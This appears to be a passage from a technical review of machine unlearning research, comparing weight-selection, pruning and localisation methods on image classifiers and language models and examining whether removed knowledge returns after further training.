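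This index would be 1 if SalUn chose the same weights for every class, and 0 if the masks overlapped no more than random ones. A value of 0.10 therefore means the masks for different classes mostly differ, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The table converts the CIFAR-10 overlaps into the share of marked weights that two masks have in common.

| Mask compared with the saliency mask for a class | Intersection over union | Weights in common |
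|---|---|---|
| Random mask | 0.333 | 50% |
| Saliency mask for another class | 0.397 | 57% |
| Saliency mask for the retain set | 0.395 | 57% |
| Same images with random labels | 0.674 | 81% |
| Same images, weights ranked by Fisher information | 0.832 | 91% |

Habbati and colleagues point out that the mask for a class overlaps with the masks for other classes at least as much as with the retain set's mask. But both overlaps are close to chance, while masks computed from the same images are much more alike. The masks evidently depend on the images, though perhaps on the particular photographs rather than the class. Comparing masks computed from separate photographs of the same class would settle this, and the paper doesn't do so.

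SalUn selected quite different weights for different classes, yet the forgotten class was still just as easy to recover as with a random mask. The correction makes this result more interesting, because it would have been unsurprising if SalUn had selected nearly the same weights every time.

### Changing only the early layers

Habbati and colleagues also froze stage 4 and the output layer and trained only the remaining weights, about a quarter of the total. The network still stopped recognising the class, with accuracy on it between 0% and 4%. Training almost any part of the network on wrong labels can apparently change its answer, which fits what Lee and colleagues found in language models.

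The internal results did depend on the region. On CIFAR-100, the original network's recovery rate was 67.9%. It fell to 25.5% with the saliency mask, the same as after retraining, but only to 59.0% when only the early layers could change. The early-layer mask covered half as many weights as the saliency mask, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. But tripling the learning rate left the recovery rate at 59.4%, which makes it unlikely that the early layers had changed too little.

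Even the match with retraining was partly superficial. Habbati and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity, using labelled images of every class including the forgotten one. It recognised 92.5% of the forgotten class's images after SalUn and 92.2% after the early-layer training, compared with 87.4% in the retrained network. (The high figure for the retrained network is a warning about this test. Features learned from other classes are enough to pick out most images of a class the network has never seen.)

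### Resetting channels

Placement had a larger effect when Torkzadehmahani and colleagues erased the chosen weights instead of training them on wrong labels. Their method, DEL, resets the chosen weights to fresh starting values, then trains them and the output layer on the retain set. It scores each weight by

|weight × gradient on the forget set|,

which is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. SalUn uses the gradient alone. For example, a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 gets a score of 0.05 from DEL, and a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 1 gets 0.5. SalUn would rank them the other way round. DEL then averages the highest scores within each channel and selects whole channels until it reaches its limit.

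Multiplying gradients by weights and selecting whole channels were both necessary to come close to the accuracy of a retrained network on the forget set. The forget set was a tenth of CIFAR-10, drawn from two classes, and the method could reset about 15% of ResNet-18. Scoring single weights by their gradients alone left accuracy on the forget set 7.6 points above that of the retrained network. Multiplying each gradient by its weight, but still scoring weights singly, left it 15.1 points too low and lowered test accuracy by 11.6 points. Selecting whole channels by gradients alone left it 12.3 points too high. With both changes, it was 1.6 points too low. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues suggest that scores for single weights are error-prone and that working with channels smooths out the errors.

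They then ran the stricter control, which chose the same number of weights or channels from each layer at random. Each mask in the table covered 16% of the network. The second row shows a slower method that searches for important channels one at a time. The first two columns of figures show how much higher accuracy on the forget set was than the retrained network's, and the last two show how much lower test accuracy was.

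| How the mask was chosen | Excess forget accuracy, chosen | Excess forget accuracy, random | Test accuracy lost, chosen | Test accuracy lost, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weights, by saliency | 8.3 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Channels, one at a time | 13.3 | 18.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Channels, by DEL | 2.9 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 1.9 |

Selecting weights by any of the scores improved forgetting by five to six points over the corresponding random selection. This is good evidence that the choice of weights matters even within layers. But selecting by score also reduced test accuracy more in every case, so the chosen weights were more important in general, not only to the forget set.

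Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested this by computing DEL's channel scores on all the training data instead of the forget set. When the images to forget were a random tenth, this increased the gap from retraining from 0.7 to 1.7 points. When they came from two classes, the gap rose from 1.6 to 2.5 points, and the gap in membership inference rose from 3.3 to 6.7. Computing the scores on the forget set helped more when that set was distinctive, as expected if the scores identify channels specific to it. Still, much of DEL's success came from finding channels that matter to the whole network.

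DEL also did better than SalUn when both could change 30% of the weights. For the two-class forget set, the gap in forget accuracy was 0.4 points for DEL and 2.8 for SalUn. For random images, it was 1.0 for DEL and 3.8 for SalUn. But fine-tuning with an L1 penalty, which doesn't choose which weights to change, also did well on the random images. Its gap was 1.8 points, and it lost less test accuracy than DEL.

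The findings most likely differ because the two methods cause forgetting in different ways. SalUn trains the network on wrong labels, which can change its answers through whatever weights are available. DEL trains only on the retain set, so nothing pushes the network away from the correct labels of the forget images. Most of the forgetting therefore has to come from the reset, which has little effect if the reset weights mattered little for those images. Pruning is more like DEL's reset in this respect. The two studies also measured different things, since Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tested only the network's outputs.

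### A test with known locations

In all of these experiments, nobody knew where training had stored the forget set. Boglioni and colleagues instead planted people's details in known weights of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion weights. Each of the six groups of people had its own 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and the other three the retain set, so the information to remove was in 15% of the eligible weights.

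Boglioni and colleagues measured how precisely each method had targeted the weights in the storage location. They scored each weight by how much the method had changed it, or by how far the method had reversed the change made when the details were planted. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the storage location scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. For example, if two storage weights changed by 0.5 and 0.2, and two others by 0.3 and 0.1, the storage weight changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so precision is 0.75. A method that ignored the location would get 0.5. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and used each method's best result.

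They tested three existing methods:

- AlphaEdit changes the outgoing weights of a few feed-forward layers, and tries to leave other facts alone.
- MemFlex uses gradients to find the parts of a model where the forget set and the retain set differ most, and changes only those.
- SimNPO can change every weight, and trains the model to make the forget-set answers less likely.

For comparison, an "oracle" method changed only the weights where the forget set was actually stored, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The table gives the results for email addresses. "Forget" and "retain" are the percentages of answer tokens the model still predicted correctly.

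| | Precision, 1B | Forget, 1B | Retain, 1B | Precision, 7B | Forget, 7B | Retain, 7B | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0.500 | 37.1 | 69.2 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | 0.500 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100 | 0.512 | 9.8 | 100 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100 | 0.911 | 1.6 | 100 | −1.5 |

Knowing the location appears to help. The oracle used a very simple training objective, yet in the smaller model it forgot far more than the other methods and kept everything it was supposed to keep. In the larger model, SimNPO forgot most of the addresses but lost almost 29 points on MMLU. MemFlex seems to match the oracle there, but its probability for the correct retain-set answers fell to nearly zero, while the oracle's was 99.9%.

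After further training on other people's details, the oracle also output fewer of the forgotten email addresses than any other method. But SimNPO, despite its low precision, did as well as the oracle on numerical details.

The oracle differs from the other methods in both its objective and the weights it changes, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two. A matched control would run the same objective on a different random 15% of the weights. The design also favours the oracle because the forget and retain details were in separate weights, so it could not overwrite the weights set aside for the retain details. Ordinary training does not separate details in this way.

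Existing methods also did not find where the details were stored. Their precision was at or barely above chance, including within the parts of the model that AlphaEdit and MemFlex had selected. But the details were in single weights scattered at random, and none of the three methods was designed to pick out single weights. Boglioni and colleagues found that a classifier could hardly tell the planted weights from the others by their values. Localisation worked far better when Qian and colleagues planted facts in larger parts of a model, so the poor scores may partly reflect how hard the scattered weights were to find.

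### Why the test is unfair to neuron removal

A method that deletes whole neurons could not have scored well in this test, because nearly every neuron has the same mix of weights. In a neuron with 2,000 eligible incoming weights, about 300 belong to the forget groups, 300 to the retain groups and 1,400 to neither. Whichever neurons a method deletes, about 15% of the deleted weights will be storage weights, and precision will be close to 0.5. The same is true of channels, attention heads and the groups that the dependency graph finds. A poor score would only show that the planted information did not follow the boundaries of neurons.

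A fairer test of selective pruning would apply it to a model with details planted in whole neurons, to see whether its scores identify those neurons. Boglioni and colleagues also tried planting details in randomly chosen whole neurons and attention heads, and in preliminary tests the models memorised about as much as they did with scattered weights. They used scattered weights for all the later experiments because these require no assumptions about the architecture.

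Planted information may differ from naturally learned information in other ways. Neither model memorised the details to a usable degree when each group contained 1% or 2% of the weights instead of 5%. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might do better to confine it to chosen weights from the start.

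### Testing necessity and sufficiency first

*Where, What, and How to Forget* starts from ordinary models and uses its swaps of activity between hazardous and harmless questions to test which parts matter before changing any weights. The capability score s is the model's preference for the correct answer over the wrong ones. The method makes two measurements for each part of the model:

- Necessity is the fall in s on the hazardous question when activity from the harmless one replaces that part's own activity.
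- Sufficiency is the rise in s on the harmless question when the part receives activity from the hazardous one.

The method adds necessity and sufficiency. This helps when two parts carry the same information, because each may then have near-zero necessity but still have high sufficiency.

The search first keeps the top fifth of layers, then the top fifth of the attention and feed-forward blocks inside those layers, and finally the top fifth of individual weight matrices. Within the selected matrices, it marks the weights with the largest product of weight and gradient, the score DEL also uses. The method then weakens directions of activity that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones, except those that general tasks also require. Finally, it briefly trains the marked weights to raise the loss on hazardous questions.

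In Qwen3-8B, an open language model with eight billion weights, average accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%. Guessing would score about 25%, so this removed roughly five-eighths of the model's advantage over guessing. The model kept 95.8% of its general performance. Gradient ascent on all the weights reached a similar 39.8% but kept only 87.4%. The effect was also specific to the subject:

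| Accuracy of Qwen3-8B | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| After removing biology | 37.8 | 61.2 | 59.3 |
| After removing cybersecurity | 64.1 | 39.9 | 59.1 |
| After removing chemistry | 64.3 | 61.0 | 38.9 |

General damage can't explain such strong selectivity. The paper also includes a control in which the method changed the same number of randomly chosen modules. When few modules were changed, using the localised ones usually reduced hazardous accuracy much more than using random ones. This advantage shrank as the number grew, as expected, since a large random selection is likely to include some of the important modules. The control matched the number of modules but not their size or depth, so part of the difference could come from choosing larger matrices or more influential layers. In a separate test, replacing the localised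 modules with an unselective choice gave the worst balance between forgetting and general performance of all the variants.

The evidence is weaker for the choice of individual weights. The paper has no control that marks different weights within the selected matrices. The usual limit of 1% of the weights applies only to the final round of training. Weakening a direction of activity can change every weight in a selected matrix, so these results don't show that the hazardous knowledge was in 1% of the weights.

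## Does the removed ability return after further training?

A model can fail a test right after unlearning and pass it again after a little more training. A relearning test checks for this by training the unlearned model briefly, often on data that doesn't contain what it forgot, and then measuring the removed ability again. If the ability returns even though nothing in the new data could have taught it, much of what supported it must still have been in the weights.

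An ability can return quickly even if unlearning removed it completely, because a model can use related knowledge to learn it again. For example, a language model that has lost every trace of Python but still knows other programming languages would probably relearn Python quickly. The control is a model retrained without the forget set and then given the same further training. The control's gain comes from ordinary learning, so only a larger gain in the unlearned model is evidence that unlearning left something behind.

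### The same training for a retrained model

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, ran this control on image classifiers. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then tried to make it forget 500 atypical photographs of aeroplanes, which networks tend to misclassify unless trained on them. A network retrained without these photographs recognised slightly under half of them. Several unlearning methods, including training on random labels, reduced accuracy to about the same level, so they seemed to have worked.

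The researchers then trained the networks for ten more epochs on the retain set alone, which contains none of the forgotten photographs. The retrained network's accuracy on those photographs did not change, but the accuracy of several unlearned networks rose to nearly 100%. These unlearned networks must therefore have kept much of what they had learned from the photographs.

The test only works on images that the retrained network initially gets wrong. That network got nearly all typical or randomly chosen aeroplanes right from the start, so there was almost no lost ability to return. The retrained network is also needed as a control when the further training includes part of the forget set. When up to 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes were put back in the training data, it got better at recognising the others too. Without the control, the same improvement in an unlearned network would have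 looked like a failure of unlearning.

In language models, whether the removed ability returns depends on the kind of text used for further training. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model forget ten of the 200 invented authors that Lee and colleagues also used. They then trained it either on questions about other details of the same authors, such as where a named author was born, or on questions about the full names of different authors. After this training, they asked it for the ten authors' full names.

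The second set brought back more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods, although it contained none of those names. Yoon, Hong and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject. A model could not easily work out an invented person's full name from related knowledge, so the names' return is strong evidence that unlearning had not fully removed them, even without a retrained control. A relearning test that uses only one kind of text can therefore miss knowledge that another kind would bring back.

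### Compensation without any training

An ability can partly survive a deletion even without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with seven billion weights, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts to remove that layer's contribution to the answer. Then they measured how the later layers' contributions changed.

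A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than in the intact model. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Suppose an attention layer adds 10 points to the score of the right answer. When a researcher removes it, a later attention layer adds 4 points more than usual and the feed-forward layers subtract 3 points less. The score falls by only 3 points, so anyone who judged the layer by this fall would greatly underestimate its normal effect. McGrath and colleagues found such underestimates for most layers. Their model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of this kind of redundancy.

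Pochinkov and Schoots cite the Hydra effect as one reason selective pruning recalculates its scores after every step. Recalculating makes the list of deleted neurons a worse guide to the original model, since a neuron chosen at the twentieth step may have done little for the skill before pruning began. The evidence for this is indirect, because McGrath and colleagues removed the outputs of whole layers, not single neurons. Recalculating also doesn't account for what other neurons might learn in later training.

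### Relearning in other neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, examined what the remaining neurons learn after others are deleted. They trained three small language models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They then ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the models on the same task.

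Pruning reduced DistilBERT's F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034, but two epochs of retraining brought it back to 0.915. F1 combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of real names the model finds. Other neurons had taken over the role of the pruned ones. The last layer's share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while the share in one of the middle layers rose from 14% to 20%. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus" as well. Neurons that took over place names had often responded to similar words before, though Lo and colleagues warn that the exact relationship is unclear.

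This recovery shows that a trained network can rebuild a function in other neurons, but it is weak evidence that the pruned network still contained the function. The retraining data had labels for more than 7,000 place names, so the researchers were teaching the task again. Recovery took two epochs and the original training on the task took only three, so relearning was not clearly faster than learning the task for the first time. The study also had no control model that had never learned the task.

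The ranking may also have missed the neurons that mattered. In DistilGPT2, deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of random neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

*Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports similar recoveries in mathematics and programming for newer models, again after fine-tuning meant to restore what pruning had damaged. The amount deleted did not reliably predict the final result. In a Qwen code model with 1.5 billion weights, the versions pruned by 10% or 15% did better after fine-tuning than the version pruned by 5%.

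Recovery is more informative when the further training uses unrelated data. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks that compute logical rules made up of several clauses, each a condition on certain inputs. After one clause was removed, training on other clauses partly restored it. The weights moved almost entirely in the direction expected if training were reversing the removal. The paper's explanation is that the network had encoded the removed clause partly with features that other clauses also use, so training on those clauses repairs the shared features. If so, the overlap that makes an ability hard to remove without damaging others also helps restore it.

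### How far the weights moved

Siddiqui and colleagues found that an ability was less likely to return when unlearning had moved the weights further from their original values. Fine-tuning with an L1 penalty, which Jia and colleagues proposed, moved the weights further than training on random labels did, and it resisted relearning better. One of the most resistant methods added random noise to every weight and then trained the network on the retain set. This method uses no information about where the network stored the images, so lasting removal doesn't require knowing their location. The most resistant methods also had the lowest test accuracy.

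Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, object that a large distance between the original and altered weights can be misleading. They added random noise to a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, which moved the weights nearly as far as their pruning method did but lowered accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Accuracy did not rise after further training, which made the removal look permanent even though there was hardly any lost accuracy to recover.

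They propose to measure which weights an update changed. For a weight W that multiplies an input signal, let f be the strength of that signal on the forget set and r its strength on the retain set. The weight's importance is then

forget importance = |W| × f / (r + ε), retain importance = |W| × r / (f + ε),

where ε is again a small constant. Chen and colleagues list the forget importance of every weight, the retain importance of every weight, and the square of every weight's change. They calculate the cosine between the first list and the changes, which is 1 if the two are proportional, and subtract the cosine between the second list and the changes. The result is the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG.

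Suppose two weights each have size 1. The first weight's input has strength 2 on the forget set and 1 on the retain set, and the second weight's input has strength 1 on the forget set and 2 on the retain set.

| Weights changed | Alignment with forget importance | Alignment with retain importance | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Both equally | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.24 | 0.97 | −0.73 |

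Making each change ten times larger would leave the scores the same. Random noise therefore scores close to zero however strong it is.

### Deleting weights that other data rarely use

Chen and colleagues turned the same idea into a pruning method, Forget-Retain Pruning. For each output of a feed-forward matrix, it scores every weight by its forget-importance rank minus β times its retain-importance rank, plus a bonus for large weights, and zeroes the 3% with the highest scores. Unlike selective pruning, it deletes individual weights and leaves the rest of the neuron in place.

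They argue that such deletions should last because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input. If the input is zero on all of the retain data, the gradient is also zero, so training on that data can't change the weight.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a local argument. Training also changes earlier layers, which can make a silent input active. Nearly every weight has some importance for both sets, so few inputs are exactly zero. The training algorithm, AdamW, also divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight with consistently small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. The argument is therefore firm for inputs that are completely silent on the retain data, but much weaker for those that are nearly silent.

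### How much returned

The main experiments again used the invented authors, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the data to be forgotten. Extraction strength is the largest fraction of an answer that a model can complete correctly when given the words before it. If the model must be given the first 15 words of a 20-word answer, the score is 0.25. The rebound is the increase in this score after one epoch of further training, averaged over training on the retain set, on the forget set and on both. Utility combines nine measures of performance on what the model should keep. The table includes the dense methods RMU and NPO, which can change any weight in the part of the model they train.

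| | Extraction before, 1B | Utility, 1B | Rebound, 1B | Extraction before, 3B | Utility, 3B | Rebound, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.064 | 0.596 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.658 | 0.016 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.561 | 0.420 | 0.054 | 0.664 | 0.284 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.487 | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.663 | 0.106 |
| Selective pruning | 0.124 | 0.486 | 0.079 | 0.187 | 0.589 | 0.204 |
| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.055 | 0.384 | 0.029 | 0.068 | 0.499 | 0.049 |

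Deleting neurons did not reliably make forgetting more durable. After selective pruning, the removed ability rebounded less than after NPO in the one-billion-parameter model, but about twice as much in the three-billion-parameter model. It rebounded least after Forget-Retain Pruning in both models, but that method markedly reduced utility. With a milder setting of Forget-Retain Pruning, the rebound was 0.058 in both models. Utility in the smaller model was then 0.494, about the same as with NPO and selective pruning, but in the larger model it was 0.555, still far below NPO's.

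It is unclear how much the penalty on weights important to the retain set contributes. For the stronger version in the smaller model, the main results list β = 0 (no penalty), while the appendix gives the same results for β = 0.05.

The choice of weights did matter when Chen and colleagues compared the two pruning methods at nearly the same distance from the original weights. The removed ability rebounded by 0.173 after selective pruning and by 0.079 after Forget-Retain Pruning, though Forget-Retain Pruning also had somewhat lower utility (0.483 against 0.539). Another comparison, at matched utility, still favoured Forget-Retain Pruning by a factor of about two to five, but it covered only RMU and not NPO, the strongest dense rival.

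The gradient argument applies best to training on the retain set alone, and some results in that setting fit it well. In a different model, Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions from 44.6% to 27.0%, and training on the retain set brought it back to 42.4%. Selective pruning lowered accuracy only to 41.4%, but accuracy did not recover after the same training (40.7%). Forget-Retain Pruning lowered it to 34.4%, and the training raised it to 37.6%.

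The larger model's results on the invented authors fit Chen and colleagues' explanation less well. After training on the retain set alone, NPO rebounded by 0.026 and Forget-Retain Pruning by 0.028. Forget-Retain Pruning was clearly better only when the training data included the forget set, although Chen and colleagues expect their mechanism to weaken in that case.

Over 30 unlearned models, the score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the rebound, meaning that higher scores tended to go with smaller rebounds. The correlation for distance was −0.36. Without the models produced by Forget-Retain Pruning, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance. But these rebounds come from training on the forget and retain sets together, so the score's correlation doesn't test the gradient argument directly.

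Much of the correlation also comes from the difference in scores between pruning and dense methods. In the smaller model, scores were roughly 0.03 for Forget-Retain Pruning, 0.004 for selective pruning and below 0.0001 for the dense methods. Chen and colleagues say the score ranks dense methods only coarsely. In the larger model, the score ranked selective pruning far above NPO, although selective pruning rebounded more.

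### Longer training

After removing 10% of the data, Chen and colleagues also trained several versions of the smaller model on the forget and retain sets together for up to ten epochs. The table gives extraction strength.

| | Before | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.126 | 0.365 |
| RMU | 0.035 | 0.461 | 0.936 | 0.999 |
| NPO | 0.085 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.820 |
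| Forget-Retain Pruning | 0.062 | 0.120 | 0.318 | 0.752 |

The further training included the answers for all the models, so some of the increase is ordinary learning. The retrained model, which provides a measure of that learning, gained 0.305 in ten epochs, while the pruned model gained 0.690 from almost the same starting point. Pruning evidently left a good deal in the weights that helped the model relearn the answers.

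This table uses a different NPO model from the main experiments. On the same forget set, the earlier NPO model had a utility of 0.402 and rebounded by 0.300 after one epoch. The one in this table had a utility of 0.568 and rebounded by 0.052, slightly less than the pruned model's 0.058. The two versions of NPO differed far more from each other than the better one did from Forget-Retain Pruning, so the advantage of pruning over dense methods is probably smaller than it appears in the main experiments.

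### Whether the deleted weights could come back

Forget-Retain Pruning sets the chosen weights to zero once. Chen and colleagues mention no mask that would keep them at zero during the relearning test, so the weights were probably free to change. If there was a mask, the weights would have stayed at zero regardless of their gradients, and the results would be weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism.

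A neuron that selective pruning deletes can't return under ordinary training, even without a mask. Its incoming weights, outgoing weights and bias are all zero, so with the usual activation functions none of them gets a gradient, even in training on the forget set.

In Chen and colleagues' selectively pruned models, the forgotten answers came back after further training, and in the larger model they came back more than after NPO. If Chen and colleagues zeroed all of a neuron's weights, as Pochinkov and Schoots did, training could not have restored the deleted neurons. In that case, other weights must have supplied the answers, and permanently deleting neurons is not enough to keep an ability from returning.

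Lasting removal doesn't show that the deleted weights held the information. Suppose an early layer stores a fact and produces a signal that is active only when a prompt asks about that fact. A single weight in a later layer passes the signal on to the answer. If pruning deletes that weight, the model stops giving the answer. Training on the retain set never activates the signal, so the weight gets no gradient and stays at zero. The ability doesn't return, but the early layer still stores the fact, and someone could read it from the model's activations.

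Boglioni and colleagues found that removal could last when they changed only the weights in which they had planted the facts, but changing other weights might also produce lasting removal. To check whether Forget-Retain Pruning deletes the weights that store the facts, one could apply it to a model with planted facts and compare the deleted weights with the known location. One could also test whether a simple classifier can still recover the forgotten answers from the pruned model's internal activity, since Chen and colleagues measured only the models' answers.
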